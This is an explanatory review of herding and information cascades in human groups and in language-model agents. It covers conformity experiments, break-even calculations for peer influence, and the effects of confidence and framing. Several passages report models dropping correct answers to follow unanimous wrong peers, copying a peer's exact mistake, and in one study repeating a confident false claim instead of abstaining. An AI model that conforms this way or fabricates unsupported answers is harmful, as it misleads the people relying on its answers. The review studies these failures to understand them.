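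In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an agent that started from that person's answer. The agents reached full agreement far more often than the people did, and their agreement did not track accuracy. About a fifth of the people had never posted a message, while the agents almost always did. Among groups matched for participation, the agents' rate of full agreement was still 34 to 44 percentage points higher.

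Models don't always give way to the group, though. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes agents built from the survey records of people who had taken part in real public deliberations. Discussing the issues had much the same effect on the agents as thinking alone, and neither changed their opinions the way the real panel's had changed. The opinions were about policy, where there may be no correct answer, and the survey records may have anchored the agents to their starting positions.

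Because feedback narrows the spread of a panel's answers, Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and from disagreement between different models. The ranges of plausible values that panelists gave with their estimates were less dependable, containing the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the test.

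## Herding in forecasting groups, human and artificial

Delphi panelists answer simultaneously in anonymous rounds. In many other groups, people answer in turn after seeing what earlier members chose. Such a group can settle on a wrong answer even when every member reasons well and wants to be right.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighboring restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially thinks there is a 51 percent chance that A is better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favor B, but the one person whose tip favors A arrives first and goes in. The second person infers that the first person's tip favored A. It cancels her own tip for B, so she relies on the initial 51 percent and also chooses A. She would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns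 nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

### How often a cascade goes wrong

The restaurant queue is an information cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how likely a cascade is to be wrong. Suppose people predict in turn whether a company will make a profit, and both outcomes are equally likely at the start. Each person has a private clue that is right two times in three, and can see earlier predictions but not the clues behind them.

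1. The first person follows her clue.
2. The second person makes the same prediction if his clue agrees with hers. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two predictions match, the third person joins them whatever her own clue says. If they differ, they cancel, and she is in the same position as the first person.

The first two predictions can turn out in three ways:

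| First two predictions | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) | 5/9 |
| Both wrong | 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) | 2/9 |
| One of each | 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 | 2/9 |

In the first two cases a cascade begins. In the third, the next two people start afresh with the same probabilities. Only about one group in 1,800 gets through ten people without a cascade, and the chance that a group eventually settles on the wrong answer is

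(2/9) ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7,

or about 29 percent. A person relying on one clue is wrong 33 percent of the time, so a queue of any length does little better than its first member. If 51 people wrote down their predictions separately, the majority would be right about 99 percent of the time.

The third person has reason to agree with the first two even when their own clue, which is as good as anyone else's, points the other way. The first prediction makes the shared answer twice as likely to be right as wrong. The second prediction multiplies those odds by only 5/4, because that prediction may have come from a coin toss. Together they give odds of 5 to 2. A contrary clue halves the odds to 5 to 4, which still favors the shared answer.

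Later agreement adds no evidence. An outsider who sees two matching predictions should give the answer a 5 in 7 chance of being right. If 98 more people make the same prediction, the chance is still 5 in 7, because they would have made it whichever clue they saw. Ten independent clues that agreed would have raised the chance to 1,024 in 1,025.

The exact figures depend on how people settle ties. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) assume that people whose evidence is balanced follow their own clue. The second person's prediction then always reveals their clue, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to 1 in 5.

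A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can break it. If someone published one contrary clue as reliable as the others, the odds would drop from 5:2 to 5:4. The next person with a contrary clue would then follow her own clue instead of the crowd. Bikhchandani and his coauthors use this fragility to explain why fashions can collapse suddenly.

### What people can see

Herding occurs when people see earlier choices without the evidence behind them. If they could see all the earlier evidence, a long enough sequence of people would almost certainly reach the right answer. More detailed answers can have much the same effect. A forecaster who lowers the group's estimate from 70 to 64 percent reveals contrary evidence that a plain "yes" would hide. However, Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people often choose round numbers, which hides small differences. Adding a middle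 option can also backfire if it is attractive enough that people settle on it too early. "I don't know" might be such an option, though the survey doesn't discuss it.

In the main version of Banerjee's model, some people have no information, much like a language model asked about something it never learned. If nobody before them has made an informed choice, they pick an option that everyone recognizes as uninformed, which works like abstention. But once someone has made an informed choice, an uninformed person copies it. Later people see two matching choices and can't tell that only one of them was informed.

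These models also assume that the clues are independent, which is unlikely for copies of one language model.

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory with almost the same odds as the profit example. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and another held one "a" and two "b". The experimenters picked an urn, privately showed each participant one ball from it, and paid them if they publicly guessed the right urn. Cascades formed in most cases where the early guesses made it rational to follow them.

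It is less clear whether the participants reasoned as the theory assumes. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein extended the experiment to 227 people in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory* (2005) and concluded that fewer than 10 percent could make the necessary deductions. People may produce the same pattern by following others out of habit.

### Herding to protect a reputation

A person can also follow the herd while believing that it is making a bad choice. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who copy one another's investments and ignore their own information because they worry about how the job market will judge them. A lecture by Moreno de Barreda (2011), *Reputational Herding*, sums up the motive as "share the blame". Capable managers tend to see some of the same evidence, so a manager who fails alone looks incompetent, while one who fails along with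 the others may just look unlucky.

Scharfstein and Stein thought this kind of herding required capable managers' information to overlap. In a comment on their paper, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that it generally does not. Suppose an investment has a 55 percent chance of success. It gains $1 million if it succeeds and loses $2 million if it fails. Two managers each have an independent clue that is right two times in three. The first gets a good clue and invests. The second gets a bad one, which cancels the first and returns the chance of success to 55 percent. For the owner, the expected result of investing again is

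0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 2 = −0.35,

a loss of $350,000. But the manager wants to have backed the outcome that actually occurs, and success is still more likely than failure. So he invests.

The remedy for herding depends on why people herd. Hiding a manager's name from the job market should remove the incentive to protect a reputation, but people who answer anonymously can still fall into an information cascade.

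Some forecasters have the opposite incentive and exaggerate their differences. *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) studied professional analysts' forecasts of company earnings. Analysts can make similar errors without copying one another, because they read the same news and miss the same surprises. The study therefore compared each forecast with both the consensus and the eventual result.

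Suppose the consensus is $1.00 a share and an analyst's own evidence points to $1.10. An analyst who herds might publish $1.05, and actual earnings would come in above the forecast more than half the time. An analyst who exaggerates might publish $1.20, and earnings would exceed it less than half the time. Bernhardt and colleagues found the second pattern, in which analysts publish forecasts further from the consensus than their own evidence supports.

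### When seeing other estimates helps

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people estimate better when they see one another's answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich about Swiss geography and crime statistics. The students answered each question five times. Between attempts, some saw the group's average or everyone's estimates, and others saw neither. The estimates of those who saw this information moved closer together and the students became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become reliably more accurate.

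*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2020) found clearer harm on Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. Users who looked at more public information, including earlier forecasts, put less weight on their own knowledge. Their individual forecasts improved, but the consensus got worse. An experiment that hid other users' forecasts for randomly chosen companies confirmed this, and Estimize switched to blind forecasting in 2015.

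Individual estimates can become more accurate while their average becomes less accurate, because the average counts the early estimates repeatedly. Suppose the true value is 100 and four people have independent estimates. Each person after the first publishes a figure halfway between their own estimate and the average of the figures already published.

| Person | Own estimate | Published estimate |
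|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 70 |
| Second | 90 | 80 |
| Third | 110 | 92.5 |
| Fourth | 130 | 105.4 |
| **Group average** | 100 | 87.0 |
| **Average individual error** | 20 | 15.7 |

The typical person is now closer to the truth, but the group's average has gone from exactly right to 13 too low. Whether exposure helps therefore depends partly on whether the user wants one good forecast or a good average. A user who combines several models' answers should collect them before the models see each other's.

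In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) placed people in networks of 40 to make and revise numerical estimates, such as the number of calories in a meal. When everyone had the same number of contacts, even the group's average became more accurate. People with worse estimates tended to revise more, as Dalkey's swingers had done. When one person was connected to everybody else, the group moved toward that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

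Equal influence helps explain the difference from the Estimize results, since an early forecast on a public website can affect many later ones. It explains the Zurich results less well, because no student there held a central position. But that study was much smaller and may have missed a modest gain.

The Good Judgment Project is stronger evidence that exchange between forecasters can help. It competed in a tournament to forecast world events, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams. Team members shared information and discussed their reasons, and they forecast more accurately than those working alone.

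Unlike the Zurich students, team members could share relevant news stories and check the ones others found. In RAND's experiments, too, adding a fact had helped much more than ordinary feedback. The best results came from elite teams of the previous year's top forecasters, so their success was partly due to who was on them.

### Models that saw a human forecast

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024), the language models GPT-4 and Claude 2, both long since replaced, first estimated the probability of real events. They then saw the median forecast from a human crowd and could revise their estimates. Their accuracy improved by 17 to 28 percent.

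Seeing the human forecast improved the models' forecasts, but averaging it with each model's first forecast would have worked better. Similarly, debate often did no better than a plain vote. The forecasting study measured forecasting error rather than fabrication, and the closest a model could come to abstaining was a forecast near 50 percent.

### A song market run by language models

Those models each saw one fixed human forecast, so their answers could not influence later ones. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) let earlier answers influence later ones. It adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs from separate online markets. In markets where listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song, small early leads grew, and different songs became hits in different markets.

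The researchers generated 48 new songs so that no model could have learned which were popular. Agents saw only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favorite types of music. It chose four titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song.

For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 separate markets, or "worlds":

- One world of 1,440 agents, who saw no recommendation counts.
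- Eight worlds of 720 agents each, who saw the counts beside titles in random order.
- Eight worlds of 720 agents each, who saw the counts and a list with the most recommended songs at the top.

The agents acted one at a time, and every recommendation raised the count that the next agent saw. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total. A world without counts shows what a model chooses without that influence, and the eight copies of the other worlds show how much the results depend on early chance.

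To measure how far the counts pulled a population from its independent choices, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = sum of p × ln(p/q),

where q is a song's share of recommendations without counts and p is its share with them. If two songs each get half the recommendations without counts, but split them 80 to 20 with counts, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or about 0.19. If nothing changes, it is zero.

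All 13 models diverged significantly from their independent choices. On average, they diverged about nine times as far as people had in Music Lab when the list was in random order, and about four times as far when popular songs came first. The eight models without a separate reasoning stage diverged two to three times as far as the five reasoning models. On the ranked list, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far as people had.

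### How much the first agents decide

The researchers also checked whether later recommendations in a world matched those of the first 30 agents more closely than they matched the songs' independent appeal. The table gives the correlations for people and four of the models; 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Appeal, random order | First 30, random order | Appeal, ranked list | First 30, ranked list |
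|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.349 | 0.925 | 0.149 | 0.986 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

(The "appeal" columns compare a song's overall share with its share in the world without counts, while the "first 30" columns compare early agents with all later ones.)

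On the ranked list, Gemma's later agents almost perfectly reproduced the choices of the first 30, which is close to an information cascade. GPT-5's agents gave their own judgment considerable weight. With the songs in random order, GPT-5 was the only model whose independent choices predicted popularity better than its early agents' choices did.

People also corrected early mistakes more reliably than the models did. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's choices into two halves and compared both with the independent ranking. Among people, the second half was closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. With songs in random order, the average correlation rose from 0.633 in the first half to 0.773 in the second. Among the models, some worlds moved toward the independent ranking and others moved away, and the average change on ranked lists was near zero. The models might still have shown some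 correction in a longer experiment.

More capable models generally herded less. The researchers compared divergence with each model's score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and other tasks. On ranked lists, higher-scoring models tended to diverge less (correlation −0.85). With songs in random order, the correlation was −0.55, just short of statistical significance. The pattern could reflect reasoning, size or training, and the study cannot separate them. GPT-5 nano, for example, is a reasoning model but diverged more than some models without reasoning. The models that herded less did not reliably correct their course either.

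Average divergence on ranked lists fell from 1.19 to 0.75 when agents could read 12 songs instead of four. An agent that reads more options depends less on the counts to decide which ones deserve attention.

The comparison with people is rough because Music Lab's participants listened to different songs and chose which to download, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People also tended to choose songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, but most of the models did not. Some of the apparent human herding on ranked lists may therefore reflect a song's position rather than its popularity. If so, the figures understate how much more prone the models are than people to follow popularity.

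More importantly, song recommendations are a matter of taste. No song was the correct choice, so the study could not measure error or fabrication, and agents that recommended nothing were not admitting ignorance. It may even be sensible to recommend songs that others like, whereas repeating a birthday does not make it more accurate. The results show that a model's early choices can influence those of its later copies, but not whether invented facts would spread in the same way.

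### The number of peers

The size of the audience matters as well as the share who agree. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied agents deciding whether to share political posts. Each agent ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and was instructed to maximize engagement. The agent saw a post and how many of its contacts supported the post, such as 2 out of 10.

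When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the agent did so between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post, although the proportion was the same. Content mattered most when an agent had few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared it, an agent shared a post supporting gun rights 82 percent of the time, but each of the other three posts at most 23 percent.

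Baumann and Starnini simulated networks of 1,000 agents and compared the results with predictions based on a single agent's responses. The predictions were accurate when they accounted for how many contacts each agent had. Predictions that used one average response for all agents often overestimated how easily posts would take off. Sharing a post is different from asserting that it is true, so these results are weak evidence of how often a model would repeat a fabrication. But they give a reason to doubt that an experiment with three peers can predict what a model will do when it sees thirty.

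## Whether agreeing peers correct a model more often than they mislead it

Peers who all give the same answer can correct a model that was wrong or mislead one that was right. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally readily, peers would correct it more often than they misled it only when they were more accurate than it was. One experiment on small models found them much easier to mislead than to correct. Later tests with other baselines, larger models and real peers mostly did not confirm this.

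### Six peers with one answer

Qu, Fu and Hu's *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, ranging from school science to logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone, then read planted answers from six named peers, in short remarks such as "I go with (B)", and answered again. The peers gave no reasons and the models could not abstain, so the study measured error rather than fabrication.

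Each model saw answers from six peers. In one condition all six were right, and in another they all gave the same wrong answer. The baseline was a mixed panel, in which three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models changed 15.6 percent of their correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the mixed panel, and 62.9 percent when the peers all gave the same wrong answer. They corrected 32.7 percent of their wrong answers after seeing the mixed panel and 51.5 percent when the peers were all right, a smaller increase.

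These averages hide large differences between the models:

| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed peers | Beneficial revision, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
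| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Qwen followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong, while Gemma mostly ignored them. Mistral gave up half of its correct answers even with a mixed panel. When the panel was unanimous, the rate at which Mistral corrected wrong answers rose more than the rate at which it gave up correct ones.

### The break-even point

Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 questions. Its peers are always unanimous, and they are right with probability q whether or not the model is. They can correct the model on 30 questions and mislead it on 70. At the average rates above, gains and losses are equal when

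30 × q × 0.515 = 70 × (1 − q) × 0.629,

which gives q = 0.74. Peers who are right 74 percent of the time correct about 11 answers and spoil about 11. If they are right less often than that, the model does better without them.

Most of this threshold comes from the model's own accuracy. A model that is usually right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Even if it accepted right and wrong answers equally readily, its peers would have to be right 70 percent of the time for it to break even. The difference in how readily it accepts them adds only four points. With each model's own rates, the break-even is 69 percent for Qwen, 76 for Llama, 78 for Mistral and 90 for Gemma, though Gemma changes its answers so rarely that its peers have little effect on its accuracy.

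The calculation assumes that the model would otherwise keep its first answer. It also assumes that a correct model never drops its answer when its peers agree with it, and that a wrong model never becomes right after reading wrong answers from its peers. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested the same four models and two smaller ones on the same pool of questions. Models that started with the correct answer abandoned it 16.2 percent of the time even when all six peers endorsed it. If the calculation uses all the rates from that study, peers would have to be right about 86 percent of the time to improve on the model's first answers.

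Part of that loss occurs even without peers. When Hu and Qu only asked the models to double-check, the models gave up 10.3 percent of their correct answers and corrected 7.6 percent of their wrong ones. Compared with double-checking alone, seeing peers' answers breaks even at about 76 percent.

Peers that make the same mistakes as the model have fewer chances both to correct it and to mislead it. Suppose the peers are right on 80 of the 100 questions. In the first row below, their errors are independent of the model's. In the second, they miss 18 of the 30 questions that the model misses.

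| Errors | Only the peers are right | Only the model is right | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24 | 14 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Largely shared | 12 | 2 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 4.9 |

When the model and its peers make the same errors, the number of corrections halves, but the model still gains slightly more correct answers than it loses because it loses so few. In the extreme case, where the peers miss only questions that the model also misses, the break-even point falls to 70 percent.

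Errors that the peers share with one another are more damaging, because they make unanimity less reliable. Six peers who are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently would almost never all choose the same wrong option, so their agreement would easily pass the 74 percent mark. Agreement among copies of one model is less reliable. Ding found that when at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed, the majority was right only 52 percent of the time. By the same calculation, peers whose agreement was right that often would help only a model that was itself right less than about 47 percent of the time.

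### Wrong answers converge

Counts of harmful and beneficial revisions leave out cases where a model moves from one wrong answer to another. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, models changed 56.8 percent of their initially wrong answers to the wrong option that all six peers had chosen. Some of the remaining wrong answers must have matched that option already, since the researchers picked it at random from the wrong ones. With mixed peers, models changed only 20.7 percent of their wrong answers to a different wrong answer.

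When models switch from different wrong answers to the same one, accuracy doesn't change, but their disagreement no longer shows that they were guessing. This would happen if three models that had each invented a different meaning for PGGB all adopted the same one. It also becomes harder for a correct minority to prevail, because Hu's tipping point rises as the wrong answers concentrate on one option.

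### Testing the asymmetry

Qu and colleagues' mixed panel favored the correct answer, which had three of the six votes, while no wrong answer had more than one. This baseline already encouraged corrections and protected correct answers, so it left less room for beneficial revision to rise, and more for harmful revision, than a neutral baseline would have.

Hu and Qu's double-check is a fairer baseline because it gives no hint about the answer. Compared with it, unanimous peers raised harmful revision from 10.3 to 66.8 percent and beneficial revision from 7.6 to 63.4 percent. The two increases differ by less than a percentage point, even though Hu and Qu made the wrong answers harder to resist by having the peers endorse each model's most likely mistake. Which answer the peers endorse matters for leading models too. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*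 (2026) reports that they conformed readily to answers close to their own but hardly at all to distant ones.

Another objection is that the questions a model first gets wrong are harder. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how much peers can help, since a model that doesn't understand a question may not recognize the right answer. But a model that knows little about a question also has less reason to resist its peers.

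The second effect seems stronger in larger models. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered alone, then again after reading that its peers had all chosen a different answer. They used questions from MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science), and SimpleQA (short factual questions without answer options). The last column repeats the break-even calculation for a model that is right 70 percent of the time.

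| Test | Correct answers lost when peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when peers were right | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25.1% | 59.6% | 50% |
| GPQA | 58.9% | 70.0% | 66% |
| SimpleQA | 82.2% | 94.3% | 67% |

(The losses include a few cases in which the model abstained or gave some other wrong answer.)

On all three tests, the models were easier to correct than to mislead. They switched from right answers to wrong ones most often where they had the least to check an answer against, and on SimpleQA they did so more often for numbers and dates than for people's names. Some of the right answers they gave up were lucky guesses. The researchers estimated that such guesses made up about 12 percent of correct answers on MMLU and up to 57 percent on GPQA. Unanimous wrong peers overturned 14.7 percent of the correct MMLU answers that a model had kept when shown a single wrong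 peer's answer.

The models in this study may have resisted better because they knew more. Across the 23 models, the more accurate ones conformed less on MMLU, while size made no difference. The setup also matters a good deal. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models seven peers that all agreed on a wrong answer, and the models adopted it only 13.3 percent of the time on average. The majority in that study was never right, so we can't tell from it whether those models were equally slow to accept corrections from a group.

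SimpleQA comes closest to testing fabrication, but a break-even point based on accuracy can mislead there because it treats a wrong answer as no worse than an abstention. The models answered only 9.4 percent of its questions correctly by themselves, so they had few correct answers to lose and would gain accuracy from peers who were right just 8 percent of the time. But when a model would otherwise have said "I don't know", repeating the peers' answer raises the net score only if the peers are right more than half the time.

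### Real peers and reasons

When experimenters plant the peers' answers, they decide how often the peers are right. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead used the real answers of five copies of GPT-4o to 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each copy answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. The copies changed 37 percent of their answers when they answered again alone, so the researchers measured peer influence only where a copy had kept its answer in that condition.

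They also adjusted for how many peers backed each copy's first answer. When at least one peer had the correct answer, wrong copies adopted it 33.1 percent of the time. Correct copies adopted a peer's wrong answer 24.4 percent of the time. Including the peers' reasoning raised both rates by nearly the same amount, to 40.4 and 32.1 percent, which weakens the idea that corrections failed in the first experiment because the peers gave no reasons.

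The asymmetry returned when no peer shared a copy's answer, the situation most like Qu and colleagues' unanimous panels. When copies saw only their peers' answers, 68.4 percent of the correct ones switched to a wrong answer, and 60.1 percent of the wrong ones switched to the correct answer. When they also saw their peers' reasoning, the figures were 95.9 and 75.8 percent. The comparison is biased toward finding harm, though, because the correct copies faced four wrong peers, while as few as one of the wrong copies' peers may have been right.

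Wrong copies stayed wrong more because they lacked correct peers than because they resisted correction. Of the wrong copies that had kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 49.2 percent had no peer with the correct answer, and only 11.3 percent had a majority of correct peers. In a further test, the researchers arranged for three of four peers to be right, and 89.2 percent of initially wrong copies ended with the correct answer, compared with 14.0 percent when one peer was right and three were wrong.

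On the disputed questions, the average copy did slightly better after reading real peers' reasoning (45.9 percent correct) than after reconsidering alone (42.2 percent). The majority vote over all 4,900 questions was 77.35 percent correct in both cases. Two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, made almost equal numbers of harmful and beneficial changes on MMLU-Pro, but with only about 40 of each per model, the test could have missed a modest difference.

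A plausible argument can make a model much more likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer. Hao and colleagues chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed each model a planted wrong answer from a single peer. Adding a plausible argument for that answer raised the share of cases in which GPT-4o adopted it from 64.4 to 87.0 percent. The share rose from 20.0 to 37.2 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4 to 54.4 percent for Qwen3-Plus.

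Models can be misled even when they have the evidence they need. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, documents or other material containing what they needed to answer. The models also read one real message from another model, which might be right or wrong. After reading it, they got wrong 11.1 percent of the questions they had answered correctly without it, and up to 32 percent in the worst combination of model and test. In 77 of the 82 harmful changes examined, the model had copied the exact mistake in the message. Overall, the messages corrected about as many answers as they spoiled when the models had their own evidence, and were much more useful when the models had none.

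### Remedies that work in both directions

Qu and colleagues tried two prompts that might help a model judge its peers' answers. In one, they told the model to reason step by step before each answer. In the other, they told it after its second answer to reflect on the whole conversation and revise if necessary. The last column again assumes a model that is right 70 percent of the time.

| Prompt | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, all right | Break-even |
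|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.9% | 52.7% | 74% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.5% | 32.5% | 72% |
| Reflection | 41.2% | 33.4% | 74% |

(The first row is slightly higher than before because it includes trials in which one peer had a title such as "team leader".)

Both prompts made the models less likely to switch to their peers' answers, but not much better at telling when the peers were right. If the peers are right 60 percent of the time, step-by-step reasoning cuts the expected loss from 8.4 to 4.4 correct answers per 100, but if they are right 90 percent of the time, it cuts the expected gain from 9.8 to 6.2. These figures are rough because the prompt also affects which questions the model gets right at first.

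Step-by-step reasoning probably reduced corrections because the model could still see its original argument when it answered again. If that argument was wrong, it could keep the model from accepting the right answer. When all peers were correct, the share of wrong models that kept their first answer rose from 27.4 to 50.3 percent with step-by-step reasoning. Reflection mostly returned models to their first answers. It reversed 41.1 percent of the harmful revisions caused by wrong peers, but also 27.7 percent of the beneficial ones caused by correct peers.

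Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off in larger models, as we would expect from Hu's argument about filtering. With their version of reflection, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct MMLU answers when peers gave wrong ones, but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. Hussain and Nielbo also wrote a prompt that told models to change their answer only for a reason they could name. With that prompt, models kept 4.9 points more of their correct answers but accepted 10.7 points fewer corrections.

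Step-by-step reasoning helped more in subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. With it, models kept 7.2 percentage points more of their correct answers and corrected 9.6 points more of their wrong ones. In MMLU subjects that depend on recall, it had no clear effect on either measure. On SimpleQA, models kept 5.9 points more of their correct answers but corrected 7.3 points fewer of their wrong ones, because a model can't derive a date it has never learned.

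## How a peer's confidence and identity change its pull

A model that can't check a peer's answer may still be influenced by how confidently the peer states it and who the peer is. For example, a model that would ignore "maybe 1912" from an unnamed peer might accept "The answer is 1912" from one labeled as an expert. In experiments, models often respond to confidence and labels that have little or no relation to who is right. Responding this way would be sensible if confident peers and experts were right more often.

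### What a confident tone is worth

Suppose a peer answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It sounds certain on 54 of the right answers and 18 of the 40 wrong ones. Its certain-sounding answers are then right 75 percent of the time (54 out of 72), so its tone helps identify which answers are right. If it instead sounded certain on 36 of the wrong answers, its certain-sounding answers would be right only 60 percent of the time (54 out of 90). That matches its overall accuracy, so sounding certain would no longer make an answer more likely to be right.

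Language models often sound almost as certain when they are wrong as when they are right. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, Hao and colleagues found that copies of GPT-4o reported an average confidence of 99.5 out of 100 when they were right and 97.2 when they were wrong. In the debates described in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), answers with a stated confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9 percent of the time, while those at 0.9 or above were right about 58 percent of the time. Debate did little to fix this, since the models' confidence in the second round closely followed their confidence in the first (correlation 0.69) and had little to do with whether they were right (0.10).

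Higher confidence doesn't reliably keep a correct model from changing its answer either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of models read a debate and discuss which of two statements was true. In panels of similar models, outnumbered models switched answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even when the correct models had reported more confidence beforehand. In diverse panels the pattern reversed.

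### Confident wording and abstention

Unlike the studies above, which measured only error, *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) also measured abstention. The researchers asked four open models difficult research questions and recorded the wrong answers each model gave from memory. They then put a model's wrong answer back into the conversation, supplied some documents and asked for an answer again.

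In one condition, the documents were on the right topic but contained neither the correct answer nor the model's wrong one, so the model usually had good reason to abstain. The wrong answer appeared in one of three forms:

- A hedged statement in the assistant's turn: "My best guess is X, but I'm not sure."
- A confident statement in the assistant's turn: "The answer is X."
- A demand in the user's turn: "I'm certain the answer is X. Please confirm it."

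The confident statement cut abstention by 31.9 percentage points for Google's Gemma 4 31B, compared with a conversation with no earlier answer. Gemma had abstained on 383 questions without the statement. With it, Gemma still abstained on 190 of them, but repeated the false answer on 160 and gave a different wrong answer on 31. The other two attempts failed. This comes close to measuring fabrication directly, because Gemma went from abstaining to giving false answers that its documents did not support.

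The effect was smaller for the other models. The same statement lowered abstention by 6.7 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano almost never abstained, whatever the wording.

The clearest evidence about tone comes from comparing the hedged and confident statements, because both appeared in the assistant's turn. When the models answered, they repeated the earlier claim 58.6 percent of the time after the hedged statement and 81.8 percent after the confident one. These percentages exclude abstentions, and the wording also affected which questions the models answered.

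The insisting user had the opposite effect on some models. Abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5, but barely changed for Gemma. The speaker, the wording and the request to confirm all changed together, so this doesn't show that confident users make models more careful. A model that replies "I can't confirm that" counts as abstaining, even if it is only responding to the request.

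It is also unclear how closely the confident statement resembles a peer's. It appeared in the assistant's turn, which normally holds a chat model's own earlier replies, so Gemma may have repeated the claim to stay consistent with itself. A peer's message usually arrives with a name or in the user's turn. Gemma had also invented the claim, which could make it more plausible to Gemma than another model's claim would be. The study therefore shows that a confident sentence can lead a model to fabricate an answer when it would otherwise abstain, but only suggests that a peer's sentence would do the same.

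The effect mostly disappeared when the documents contained the correct answer. Gemma, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss then repeated the confident false claim in at most 3.0 percent of their responses. Nemotron still repeated it in 27.5 percent, compared with 7.5 percent when the claim was hedged.

### Figures that look authoritative

Numbers and technical terms can also make a message seem well founded. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) tested whether numbers and technical terms make models answer questions nobody can answer. Aggarwal asked twelve leading models whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later. They could give a probability, search the web or decline, and Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment.

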